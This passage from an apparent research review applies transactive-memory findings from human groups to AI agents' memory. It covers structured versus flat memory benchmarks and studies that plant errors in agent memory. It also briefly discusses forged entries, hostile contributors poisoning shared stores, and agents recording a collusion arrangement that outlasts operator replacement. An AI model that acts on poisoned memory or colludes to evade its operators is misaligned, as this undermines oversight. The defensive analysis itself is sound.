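Without instructions, couples beat strangers by about four items, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The imposed plan cost couples nearly eight items, which is much stronger evidence. The strangers' small gain from the plan could have been chance. (Elsewhere in the paper the strangers' averages are 25.4 and 30.8, but the pattern is the same.)

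Couples had something like a directory. They agreed on which partner knew more about 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 for guessing. It is less clear that they used it to divide the work. If they had, couples left to themselves should have duplicated less of each other's recall than strangers did, but the number of items both partners recalled and the number only one recalled rose and fell together across the four conditions. Couples also scored higher individually, recalling 18.9 items per person against 16.3 for strangers. Partners could not consult each other during the test, so the experiment did not cover retrieval from another person.

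A further analysis of 21 pairs with assigned subjects suggests what went wrong. People in real couples fell furthest behind people paired with strangers on items from subjects that they already considered their own and that the experimenter had also assigned to them. They recalled 17 per cent of these items, while people paired with strangers recalled 28 per cent. Explicitly assigning people a subject they already handled seems to have hurt their recall of it, although Wegner and colleagues had not predicted this and call the finding preliminary.

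### Work groups, and groups that change

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) extended the theory from couples to work groups. They taught students to assemble a radio, training some groups together and the members of other groups separately. When the groups later built the radio, those trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a later experiment a team-building exercise did not bring separately trained groups up to the same level.

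Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) then replaced shared training with a ranking of one another's skills, which they gave to group members before the task. The members had not talked to each other, yet the ranking improved both their transactive memory and their performance. An accurate directory can therefore come from outside the group, which matters for agents because someone can write one down.

Directories also go out of date. In *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* (2007), Lewis and colleagues replaced some members of groups that had already worked together. The groups kept relying on the division of labour the remaining members had developed, and their performance suffered. It helped to have the remaining members reflect, before the task, on what the group knew.

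Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Bachrach and colleagues of 76 studies on how transactive memory relates to performance. The link was stronger in countries where people accept larger differences in power and identify more closely with their groups, so no single effect size describes all teams, let alone teams of agents. In the most common questionnaire, members rate their team's specialisation, coordination and trust in one another's knowledge. These are signs of a working directory of who knows what, but a team may rate itself highly on all of them simply because it has just done well.

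Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2019) note in *Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples* that groups of strangers lose items when they recall together, and that results vary even among intimates. The review *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018) lists measuring whether a group's memory is more than the sum of its members' memories as a core difficulty for transactive memory theory. The couples experiment illustrates this problem because its main effect appeared in each person's own score.

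### Tampering with a saved list

People also store information in files that someone else may be able to change. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice such changes. Students at the University of Waterloo heard a list of about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a text file. The screen with the file then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When they got the file back, they reported which words they had heard. The file was unchanged in the first three rounds, which gave the students reason to trust it. In the fourth, the researcher added a word at the top or in the middle of the list while the students were counting.

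| Experiment | Participants | Accepted the word with the file open | Picked it out when told a word might have been added | Accepted it later without the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | All copied it; average confidence 79% (middle), 46% (top) | 28% (middle), 53% (top) | No test |
| 2 | 40 | All copied it; average confidence 50% | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 120 | 78% (middle), 77% (top) | 18% (middle), 27% (top) | 45% (middle), 50% (top) |

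Everyone copied the word in the first two experiments, but this overstates their trust because they had nothing to lose by copying it. In the first experiment, 19 of the 72 people wrote the word down while giving it zero confidence. The third experiment is more informative because participants judged each word separately on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" presented. They accepted 98 per cent of the real words and about 78 per cent of the added ones. When the same people later judged new words without any file, they accepted only 4 per cent, so they evidently accepted the added words because those words were in their own notes.

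When asked in the third experiment whether anything stood out in the final list, only 5 per cent of people showed any knowledge of the change. There were still traces of doubt, as people took about 1.6 seconds to accept a word added in the middle of the list, compared with 1.1 seconds for an original word in that position.

In the second and third experiments, participants took a surprise test without the file. In the second, they accepted the added word almost as often as real words from the same list (60 against 66 per cent). The gap was wider in the larger third experiment (about 48 against 70 per cent). Risko and colleagues conclude that the tampering created false memories. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, because participants had just seen the added word and had to say which list it came from. They also wrongly accepted 35 to 40 per cent of the words from the previous list.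 After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between those words and the added word was no longer significant in either experiment.

Risko and colleagues suggest that people are so easy to fool because they make less effort to remember a file's contents when they expect to have it later. They also know this about themselves, so an entry they don't remember doesn't alarm them. Real notes may be more vulnerable than these lists because months can pass before anyone rereads them, while the students waited less than a minute. But the words in the lists were unrelated, so the students couldn't spot a false one by reasoning. A careful reader could catch a false note about a payment system if it contradicted the code or another note.

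### Whether a warning helps

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, used nearly the same task to find out what makes people more watchful. In the first two experiments, participants learned after the fourth round that the researchers had added a particular word to their file. The researchers then added another word in a fifth round. In the third experiment, they did not mention tampering. Instead, before the final list, they told half the participants that their file would not be available, but then provided it anyway with a word added.

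| Experiment | Participants | Added word accepted: no warning | Added word accepted: warning | Real word accepted: no warning | Real word accepted: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: notice of tampering, same people before and after | 32 | 94% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 2: notice of tampering, separate groups | 160 | 58% | 41% | 88% | 90% |
| 3: told to expect no file | 160 | 66% | 44% | 94% | 91% |

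The second experiment gives the clearest estimate of the effect of telling people that someone has altered their file, because it has a comparison group. Among people who got this notice, acceptance of the added word fell from 78 per cent in the fourth round to 41 per cent in the fifth. Among those who did not, it fell from 65 to 58 per cent. The notice therefore accounts for a drop of roughly 30 percentage points, but two in five people who had just received it still accepted the next alteration.

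Both kinds of warning made people better at telling real entries from false ones without making them reject real words more often, which is more useful than general suspicion. In the third experiment, 75 per cent of the people who had expected no file could pick out the added word, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Pereira and colleagues think the first group tried harder to learn the list and so had a better memory to compare the file with, though the file's unexpected return may also have made them suspicious.

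### People who treat AI as a memory partner

Researchers have begun to apply the theory to people who work with AI. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who regularly use AI tools for text, programming or research. The participants had learned what the tools were good at, but the information a tool had about them was lost when they opened a new chat. Members of a human team each keep track of what the others know, but here only the person did.

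The participants also kept using the AI although they did not fully trust it. They were comfortable letting it reword material they had already checked, but verified its output when it supplied new facts. One participant said that a supervisor's word, by contrast, was enough. Meske and colleagues propose that people's directories now contain trust markers, which record when to verify a partner's knowledge as well as what the partner knows. OpenClaw's origin labels do something similar for an agent's memory. The forgetting that the participants described is a limitation of the tools they used, which external memory is meant to fix.

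Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Students who felt confident in their partnership with AI had more practical experience with it, but confidence did not directly predict critical thinking. Experience was related to critical thinking only through the habits of dividing work with the tool and reworking its output instead of accepting it. The students were surveyed only once, and critical thinking was measured by one yes-or-no question about their own behaviour, so the survey cannot establish causation. Akgun and Toker also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking and self-confidence with more. If the same holds for auditors, they may check an untidy text file more than a project record that inspires confidence.

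### Agents that reuse one another's work

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store for agents and named it after Wegner's theory. When an agent completes a task, the software splits its observations and actions into pieces of up to five steps and saves them. Another agent can search the store at any point in its own task. The software matches that agent's task, last five steps and current observation against the stored situations and returns what an earlier agent did next. The agents need no joint training and never talk to each other.

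In the tests, 34 language models used the store in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. On 274 ALFWorld tasks, average success rose from 47.1 per cent without the store to 55.1 per cent with a plain similarity search. It reached 64.3 per cent when a separately trained ranking program chose among the 20 closest matches. The average number of steps fell from 11.8 to 10.3. On 88 WebArena tasks, success rose only from 18.2 to 20.5 per cent, or two more tasks. One of the three ranking methods eliminated that gain.

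The ranking program is the part most like a directory. Its 44 inputs include facts about the agent that produced each history, such as its benchmark scores, and Kim and colleagues describe this as a way to model trust in producers. Their analysis suggests that these facts helped predict which histories would be useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from 55.1 to 64.3 per cent came from them.

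Agents benefited from the histories of weaker models as well as stronger ones, and the size of the ability gap made little difference. Three producers supplied 98.6 per cent of the ALFWorld store, but 31.8 per cent of what agents retrieved came from the other 31. A directory that ranked producers only by overall ability or by volume would have left out many of the useful histories.

The store is more like a library than a couple's memory, because no agent is responsible for remembering a subject for another. It accepts only successful histories, as scored by the benchmark. Software teams seldom have such a reliable measure of success, since a fix can pass every test and still be wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test hostile contributors, which they name as a limitation. The success filter would accept a history that completes its task but takes a harmful step along the way.

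### Predictions for agents

A team of agents should work better if each can tell which agent or entry to consult on a subject. The human evidence for this comes from small laboratory groups of students, and the improvement from better ranking in ALFWorld is consistent with it. If a structured record stores the author of each entry, software can use it to work out who has recently solved a given kind of problem. PROJECTMEM has no author field, so it could not support this. A flat file can also hold a directory of who knows what, but someone has to keep it current, which gives a structured record with authors an advantage.

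A directory that is out of date may be worse than none. Let $a$ be the share of its entries that are correct, $p_s$ the chance of getting the right answer from the right source, $p_w$ the chance when the directory points to a wrong one, and $p_0$ the chance when an agent searches without a directory. The directory helps only if

$$a\,p_s + (1-a)\,p_w > p_0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > \frac{p_0 - p_w}{p_s - p_w}.$$

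If the three chances are 90, 30 and 60 per cent, the directory is worth having only when more than half its entries are correct. Stale entries do harm when agents stop looking once they find a name in the directory. If agents search elsewhere when the answer seems doubtful, $p_w$ moves closer to $p_0$ and stale entries do less harm.

Unclear duties can also leave gaps in the record. Wegner and colleagues warn that after a change of roles, each partner may fail to store something because the other seems responsible for it. Two agents could likewise leave a failed test unrecorded because each expects the other to record it. The experiment with couples supports this only indirectly, because it showed that a new plan for who remembers what disrupts an old one, but did not track who had relied on whom.

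The prediction that agents will trust their own notes too much has broader support, from six experiments with 584 participants, but all six come from one research group and used lists of words. The participants had also typed the list themselves a minute earlier and could judge whether a word felt familiar, whereas an agent in a new session does not remember writing its notes. A warning that the memory may contain false entries should therefore help an agent much less than a person, unless the agent can also check a second source, such as a command log. An experiment could test this by giving agents the warning, the second source, both or neither. The human percentages cannot be used to estimate how often attacks on agents succeed, which requires experiments on agents.

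Risko and colleagues suspect that people accept an addition more readily when it fits the rest of the list. Likewise, a forged decision in a structured record, with a plausible author, date and source, may convince an agent more easily than a stray sentence in a text file. But software can compare either kind of memory with a protected copy and flag every change made from outside, a check the students could not make. This defence fails if the agent copies a false claim from a web page into its notes, because the change then looks like normal use.

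Finally, habits will probably outlast the agents that formed them. In the groups that Lewis and colleagues studied, the remaining members kept the old division of labour. Agents can record theirs in a file, where it could survive even if an operator replaces all of them. That is useful if the habit is a sound coding convention, but harmful if it is an outdated assignment of roles or an arrangement to collude. This prediction, too, extends a result from small laboratory groups to a different kind of team. The remedy that worked for those groups would be easy to try with agents. Whenever a model is added or replaced, the others would review who does what before they continue.

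## Controlled comparisons of structured and flat memory in agents

Researchers can test whether predictions from human records hold for agents by giving the same agent the same project history in different forms. The most direct test of this kind is *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (August 2026), which compares MOOSEDev, a structured memory, with a vector store and with flat files. The paper's author, James Adam, works for Trivyn, which makes MOOSEDev.

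### A typed graph against notes and vector memory

MOOSEDev keeps decisions, lessons, constraints, reasons and approaches to avoid as separate records in a graph. Two small ontologies, formal vocabularies for the kinds of record and the relations between them, define 20 classes and 51 properties. A record can have a status, an author, a time, and links to its reasons, the part of the software it affects and the record it supersedes. When an agent asks for current guidance, MOOSEDev uses fixed rules to follow the links, leave out superseded records and rank the rest. It uses a language model only to interpret the question and write the answer.

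Adam tested five conditions with one coding agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models:

- no memory
- flat notes, meaning the project's documentation as ordinary files the agent could search
- Mem0, the vector store, which extracted its own memories from the same documentation
- the text of the graph's records without their types and links, searched with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query
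- the typed graph

The project was CodeGraph, an open-source developer tool developed outside Trivyn. Its documentation yielded 835 records in the graph and 553 memories in Mem0. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, accepting paraphrases but not on-topic answers with wrong facts.

| Kind of question | What the agent must find | Typed graph | Mem0 | Flat notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every record of a certain kind | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
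| Absence | Records that lack something | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Supersession | Which record replaced which | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Without memory, the agent scored zero on all three. The most informative comparison is between the typed graph and its own text, because both had the same content. Adam compared them using F1, a score that is high only if the agent finds most of the expected items and adds few wrong ones. The typed graph scored 0.90 and its bare text 0.34. On a private project, the scores were 0.94 and 0.25. The graph's lead therefore came from its types, links and queries.

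The near-perfect scores call for caution. Adam took some of the correct answers from primary sources and others from queries in SPARQL, a graph query language. If those queries ran on MOOSEDev's own graph, as seems likely, a score of 1.00 shows that the agent could run the right query, but not that the graph fully describes CodeGraph. The agent with flat notes also had a harder task, because to list every constraint it had to decide which sentences in the documentation counted as constraints, whereas the graph already labeled them.

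### Why a ranked search cannot show that a list is complete

The number of top-ranked entries that a vector store returns is usually called *k*. Suppose a project's memory has 200 entries, 12 of them about failed attempts to fix the payment system, and the search returns five. Even a perfect ranking finds only 5 of the 12, or 42 per cent. With *n* relevant entries, the share found is at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

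This fits Adam's finding that the systems did equally well when the answer had two items and that the graph's lead grew as answers got longer. The answer to one benchmark question had 122 items, so a search that returned ten entries could find at most 8 per cent of them.

Raising *k* to 12 would not solve the problem, because the agent has no way to determine in advance that there are 12 entries to find. The search also returns *k* entries whatever the query. If the agent searches for attempts to use payment interface C and there were none, it still gets the five nearest entries, which are about A and B. It would get the same five if an attempt with C ranked sixth. Missing information is even harder to find. A decision with no recorded reason contains no words about the gap, so its text doesn't match the query. Software that checks the reason field of every record can find all such decisions.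 An empty result means that there are none in the store, although, as with hospital problem lists, some may never have been recorded.

This weakness comes from ranked search, not from plain text. An agent that loads a short file whole sees every entry. The command grep returns every line that contains a given string, so if a team begins each such entry with "failed payment attempt", grep will list all 12. The fixed wording then serves the same purpose as a typed field. Documentation written for people seldom follows a convention that strictly, which may partly explain why the flat notes scored so low.

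### Relevance, cost and current decisions

The graph had little advantage on simple relevance questions, where the agent needs to find a passage on the right topic. It covered 82 per cent of the expected content and used about 35,000 tokens, while Mem0 covered between 67 and 90 per cent with about 40,000. Complete lists took more tokens. The graph needed between 78,000 and 167,000 for the 122-item answer, but the other systems could not produce it however many they used.

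The graph's lead over the baseline stayed roughly constant as the store grew from 50 to 634 records, although Adam had expected it to widen. At the largest size, the graph placed a correct record among its first five results 84 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the baseline. Adam concludes that better retrieval alone would probably not justify the system.

Other trials tested currency, which is whether the agent gives the decision now in force. Across four real reversals and four models, the graph supplied the current decision in all 40 trials. This follows from the design, as long as someone has added the link showing that the new decision replaced the old one. Mem0 also scored 100 per cent on the one reversal Adam tested it with. When the agent had the graph's text without the links, it gave the current decision in only 1 of 13 trials. Those trials used the only reversal in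 which the old record ranked above the new one, so they show how badly text search can fail but don't measure how often it fails.

Adam is also running a live trial on two of Trivyn's own codebases. It includes 16 fixed questions about reversed decisions. The earlier versions of these decisions are no longer in the code, so the agent can't answer from the code alone. Each month, answers from agents with and without the graph will be compared by a grader who doesn't know which are which. Trivyn will retire the system if it provides fewer than four useful assists that cite a record per project per month.

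In the first 21 days, Adam counted 71 unprompted assists and 38 misses, in which the graph gave unhelpful results or lacked something it should have held. The planned measure is the monthly trend, which three weeks is too short to show. There is no comparison group, so the agent may have found some of the same information without the graph.

### Agents that search plain files

Other studies suggest that an agent with good search tools can do well without typed records. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has 451 questions about websites that agents had used, such as how a page changes after an action or which recurring fault to avoid. Each memory method had to find the evidence in records of up to 500 earlier task attempts, with about 115 million tokens in total. The same small model then answered from what each method found.

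| Method | Correct answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over excerpts and notes | 48.5% | Under 1 second |
| Searches over separate stores of observations, events and notes | 57.8% | About 26 seconds |
| Codex, a coding agent, searching the raw files | 69.3% | About 182 seconds |
| Codex with instructions, an index and a helper script | 72.5% | About 124 seconds |

Codex searched for evidence using GPT-5.4-mini with a very high reasoning setting, while the similarity-search methods used a small open model, so the difference in models may account for some of the gap. When Wu and colleagues removed the index, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points or less, but the average search took about 50 per cent longer.

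The files in this experiment were raw records of what agents did, more like an untyped append-only log than a MEMORY.md that an agent keeps rewriting. So the result supports keeping the original records and searching them well, but it is weak evidence for a flat file of edited notes.

Letta, a company that makes memory software, reports a similar test in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025). Its agents scored 74 per cent on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, using ordinary file operations instead of specialised memory tools. However, LoCoMo is a poor test of long-term memory because its conversations average only about 16,000 tokens, which a current model can read all at once. Spencer's *Ground Truth First* (2026) also cites an audit that found errors in 6.4 per cent of LoCoMo's answer key and a grading model that accepted 63 per cent of deliberately wrong answers.

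The program that runs the agent, often called a harness, can matter more than the way the memory is stored. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about past conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, but scores depended strongly on the harness and on how it passed search results to the model. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), three harnesses used the same model to search the same raw files and scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9. The lowest score came from Codex, which had done very well in *LongMemEval-V2*. A plain BM25 search scored 82.1.

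### Rankings that change with the test

No type of memory has come out best in every comparison. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets. Zep, a graph that marks outdated relations as invalid, did best on questions about facts that had changed. It answered 44.4 per cent correctly, against 20.0 per cent for a model that read the whole history. On database tasks, where the order of earlier operations matters, systems that preserved the raw history did best. The most structured systems took far longer to build and search their memories, but were not consistently more accurate. Two of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, one of the stronger systems in the test.

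In Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues' *MEME* (2026), a single Markdown file had the best average score of six memory systems (0.42), about the same as giving the model the whole conversation (0.41). Graphiti, a graph memory, scored 0.03. Yet Zep, which is built on Graphiti, handled changed facts best in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, models and settings, and their results show that knowing a system is called "graph memory" is little help in predicting how well it will perform.

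*MEME* also includes questions about facts that depend on other facts. For example, a user says that a change in health condition would mean a different medicine, later reports the change, and then asks which medicine to take. None of the six systems answered more than 5 per cent of these questions correctly when running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, raised the Markdown file's score to 32 per cent, at about 70 times the cost. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on and updated the dependent fact when the condition changed. The same model did not help Graphiti, because splitting the text into relations removed the conditions that free text can keep.

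Spencer found that the ranking can also change as the history grows. Spencer generated nine weeks of chats and emails for six invented users and tested each memory on the same kinds of questions after three, six and nine weeks.

| Memory | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Vector store | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Typed graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
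| Graph with a summary on top | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |

The summary fell behind because it dropped old facts to stay within its size limit. Its accuracy on the oldest material fell from 96 to 72 per cent, while a model that read the full history still answered almost all of those questions. Adam's test of store size varied how many records were searched, not how many were removed to meet a size limit, which may be why the graph's lead did not grow there. Claude Code's index file has a size limit, so it could lose old material in the same way. Spencer's evidence comes from only six simulated users, and Spencer has released a memory library based on the winning design.

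Spencer's results also complicate the case for supersession links. On 81 questions about past values, the model answered 79 correctly when the new entry mentioned the old value in a sentence, and 72 when the values were stored as separate dated versions. Showing the model retired versions exposed it to outdated values again, so a link helps most if the software uses it to decide which entries the model sees.

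These experiments suggest that structured memory helps most with questions about a whole collection, such as which entries are of a given kind, whether any entry is missing something, and which entry is current. It gives no consistent advantage when the answer is in one passage. An agent often needs only one passage, such as the command that runs the tests. An auditor is more likely to ask for every payment change that lacks an approval, so auditors may gain more from a structured record than the agents that write it do.

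### Instruction files and task lists

Files such as AGENTS.md are among the most widely used flat memories, although people write many of them and they may change little between sessions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help coding agents. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file and with a model-generated file. For the 138 tasks, the study also tested each agent with the developers' own file.

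| Comparison with no file | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 tasks | −0.5 | +20% |
| Generated file, 138 tasks | −2 | +23% |
| Developers' file, 138 tasks | +2.4 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents followed the instructions, using the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Overviews of the project did not lead them to the relevant code any sooner.

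The measure of success was whether the new code passed its tests. A file could still help an agent follow a convention or an earlier decision that no test covers. The agents obeyed these files, which suggests that a wrong instruction could affect their work as much as a right one.

Records of specific past fixes may help more than general overviews. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCoder, a system that uses a model to turn old code changes into entries with fields for the problem, its root cause and the solution. With MemCoder, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 77.8 per cent of 500 coding tasks, up from 68.4 per cent. MemCoder also adds a second agent that writes tests, so the memory alone may not explain the whole gain. The comparison also doesn't show whether the same history in a flat file would have worked as well.

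Fields may also make an agent less likely to overwrite the file it maintains. In a 2025 account of agents that work over many sessions, Anthropic described keeping the task list in JSON, a text format with named fields and values, because models overwrote Markdown more readily. This observation comes from engineering practice rather than a controlled comparison, and newer models may behave differently. A JSON file is still plain text that an agent can edit, so a team can try this without a database.

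### What careless capture costs

Careless entry can cancel the benefit of structure, as it can in human records. Adam reports that when the writer records everything as undifferentiated text, the graph does no better than free text. In the live trial, 35 of the 38 misses came from one project, whose graph Adam had built from a thinner history of code changes. A misleading description of one code change also gave the graph a false reason for a decision and got into an answer key Adam was using to test the graph.

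Spencer measured the effect of errors in writing to memory more directly, by checking each memory against the facts behind the simulated chats and emails. The system got 24.2 per cent of questions wrong when it had distorted or omitted the relevant fact in memory, but only 1.6 per cent when it had stored the fact properly. The true effect may be smaller, because some facts may be harder both to store and to use, and the same model graded the memories and the answers.

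In *IFCMemoryBench*, Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of memory on 143 tasks about digital models of buildings. With a Markdown file with citations as memory, 54.4 per cent of answers were correct when the memory systems read only users' messages, but only 24.5 per cent were correct when they also read the agent's replies. In the second condition, the best and worst of the four memories differed by only about 15 points. The memory's input therefore mattered more than its architecture, although the benchmark exaggerates this effect because the researchers put all the lasting facts in users' messages.

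In a rare test of provenance within a flat format, the same study compared a Markdown file that cited the original message behind each fact with one that did not. The file with citations supplied the key facts in 43 per cent of tasks, compared with 25 per cent for the other. It also led to more correct answers (24.5 against 17.6 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. Mem0 did best with one model, and the file with citations did best with another model that searched the memory more thoroughly.

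An exact query can lose its entire advantage over search if agents record events poorly. In the example of the 12 failed payment attempts, a search that returns five entries finds at most five of them. If the agents had labelled only five attempts correctly, a query of the typed record would also find five, and the agent or auditor who ran it would be more likely to assume the list was complete than one who ran the search.

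## Experiments that trace an error through an agent's memory

An error in an agent's memory can persist after the entry that first contained it is gone. Suppose a coding agent misreads a log and notes that a project's tests fail unless they run one at a time. In the next session it reads the note, runs the tests one at a time, sees them pass and saves a record of the run. The record is accurate, but it looks like support for a false claim. Researchers measure the effect of such an error by running the same agent with and without it.

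### Agents repeat their own past mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) made an early and clear measurement of this loop in three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent stored past tasks with its own outputs and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for a new task. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes.

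Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of those mistakes by running a second version of the driving agent. For each task, it retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path instead of the one the agent had produced. The ordinary agent did worse from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or let a language model choose what to store. When it stored only outputs close to the correct answer, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary agent overtook the version with corrected examples.

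The choice of what to store affected all three agents, though the network agent only slightly:

| What entered the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

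All three agents did worse when they stored every output than when they stored nothing new, though the network agent did only slightly worse. The filter in the last row used the benchmark's own answers, so that row shows what a near-perfect reviewer could achieve. The results of deletion also depended on the quality of the judge. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the strict filter removed entries that had led to poor results, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model decided what to remove. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge might do better.

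### How far one wrong fact travels

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed single errors through a memory built from long conversations with text and images. They took questions that the system had answered correctly and altered the record behind each answer so that it left out the needed fact or gave a plausible wrong value. The system carried the altered memory through the rest of the conversation, merging records as usual, and answered the question again.

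A rerun can change an answer by chance because each later model call gets slightly different input. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated each of these runs with a control edit that reordered the record's sentences without changing any facts. The effect of the error is the difference in failure rate between the two sets of runs.

| | Fact left out | Fact replaced by a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
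| Number of injected errors | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Share of wrong answers that quoted the altered record | 62% | 97% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 3% | 2% |
| Effect of the error | 25 points | 43 points |

Wrong values did more harm than missing ones, and the agent usually treated them as evidence for its answer. They raised failures by 68 points when no other record or image in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did.

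When the model that had built the memory checked its own answers against the stored records, it detected no problem in two thirds of the cases with a wrong value. After Jiang and colleagues identified the wrong answers, the model mostly attributed the errors to its reasoning, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer. They used one model for this analysis and planted one error at a time. Several records that agree on the same wrong value would probably be even harder to catch.

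A conversation can also renew an error from outside the memory. If an assistant wrongly says that a museum closes at six, it may save the claim, but the user may also ask what to do after leaving at six. The second question brings the error back even if the memory is clean. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated the two routes by running four versions of each conversation. The memory received either a correct or an erroneous reply, and so, independently, did the simulated user who wrote the next question. If $Y$ is the share of conversations that show the error at a later turn, then

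$$\text{memory effect} = Y_{ec} - Y_{cc}, \qquad \text{question effect} = Y_{ce} - Y_{cc}.$$

The first subscript shows whether the reply stored in memory was erroneous (*e*) or correct (*c*), and the second shows the same for the reply the user saw.

Each conversation had 15 turns, and the error entered at turn 3. With Qwen2.5-7B, an error that entered by both routes raised the share of replies containing it by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by 4 points twelve turns later. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to direct questions about the fact, so an observer who read only the ordinary replies would have concluded too early that it was gone. The memory route generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect.

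Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair the conversations shortly before the third turn after the error:

| What they restored | Reduction in the remaining error |
|---|---|
| The conversation history | 27.5% |
| The memory | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

An operator who corrects a memory file during a session should therefore also restart the session, or the agent may pick up the error again from the conversation. The near-complete repair is a best case, because the researchers had an error-free version of the same conversation from which to copy a clean memory and history.

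Xiao and colleagues also compared two forms of memory. One was a single running text that a model rewrote after every turn, much like a flat memory file. The other kept each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three that shared the most words with the question. The error gradually disappeared from the running text but stayed in the separate entries.

This result shows the risk of keeping separate entries without a way to retire them. The store had no status field or supersession link to mark the wrong entry as replaced. But the comparison measured whether the error was still in memory, and a wrong entry does no harm if the agent never retrieves it. Rewriting can also remove true facts as easily as false ones, as the size-limited summary in Spencer's test did.

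### Keeping the evidence beside the conclusion

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested what a memory must contain for a later reader to correct it. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46. A planted note puts the pens at $27, so the model arrives at $55. The software then shortens the conversation to a memory note of limited length. In a new session, the model receives a message that the pens subtotal is wrong, without the right figure. The table shows how often the model then reached the correct total.

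| What the note kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| The wrong total and neutral filler | 0% | 0% |
| The purchases, without the total | 99% | 100% |

The zeros were unavoidable, since nobody can recompute a total without the prices. The filler shows that a longer note doesn't help unless it contains the right information.

When the models could not recompute the total, Llama and Grok both declined to answer if the note was empty. If the note contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17 per cent of cases and Grok in 57 per cent. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions when they could answer in free text. When the software required them to enter a number, they returned the wrong total from the note in 72 to 100 per cent of cases. Agents often act through forms and tools with required fields, so a stored conclusion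 without its evidence can be worse than no memory.

Kwon then linked sessions into a chain. At each step, Kwon revealed one more purchase and asked for the running total. Only a note of at most 200 characters carried over to the next step. Kwon planted one wrong subtotal at the first step and sent a correction after the last.

| Steps in the chain | Wrong steps when notes kept the total (Llama / Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Corrected at the end, notes kept the total | Corrected at the end, notes kept the purchases |
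|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 12% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 17% / 12% | 88% / 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 8% / 0% | 75% / 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The same chains without a planted error produced no wrong totals, so repeated summarising alone did not cause the failures. When the notes kept only the total, one early mistake made nearly every later step wrong. Notes that kept the purchases did much better until the list exceeded the 200-character limit. At eight steps the list never fitted, and the stronger model did no better than the weaker one.

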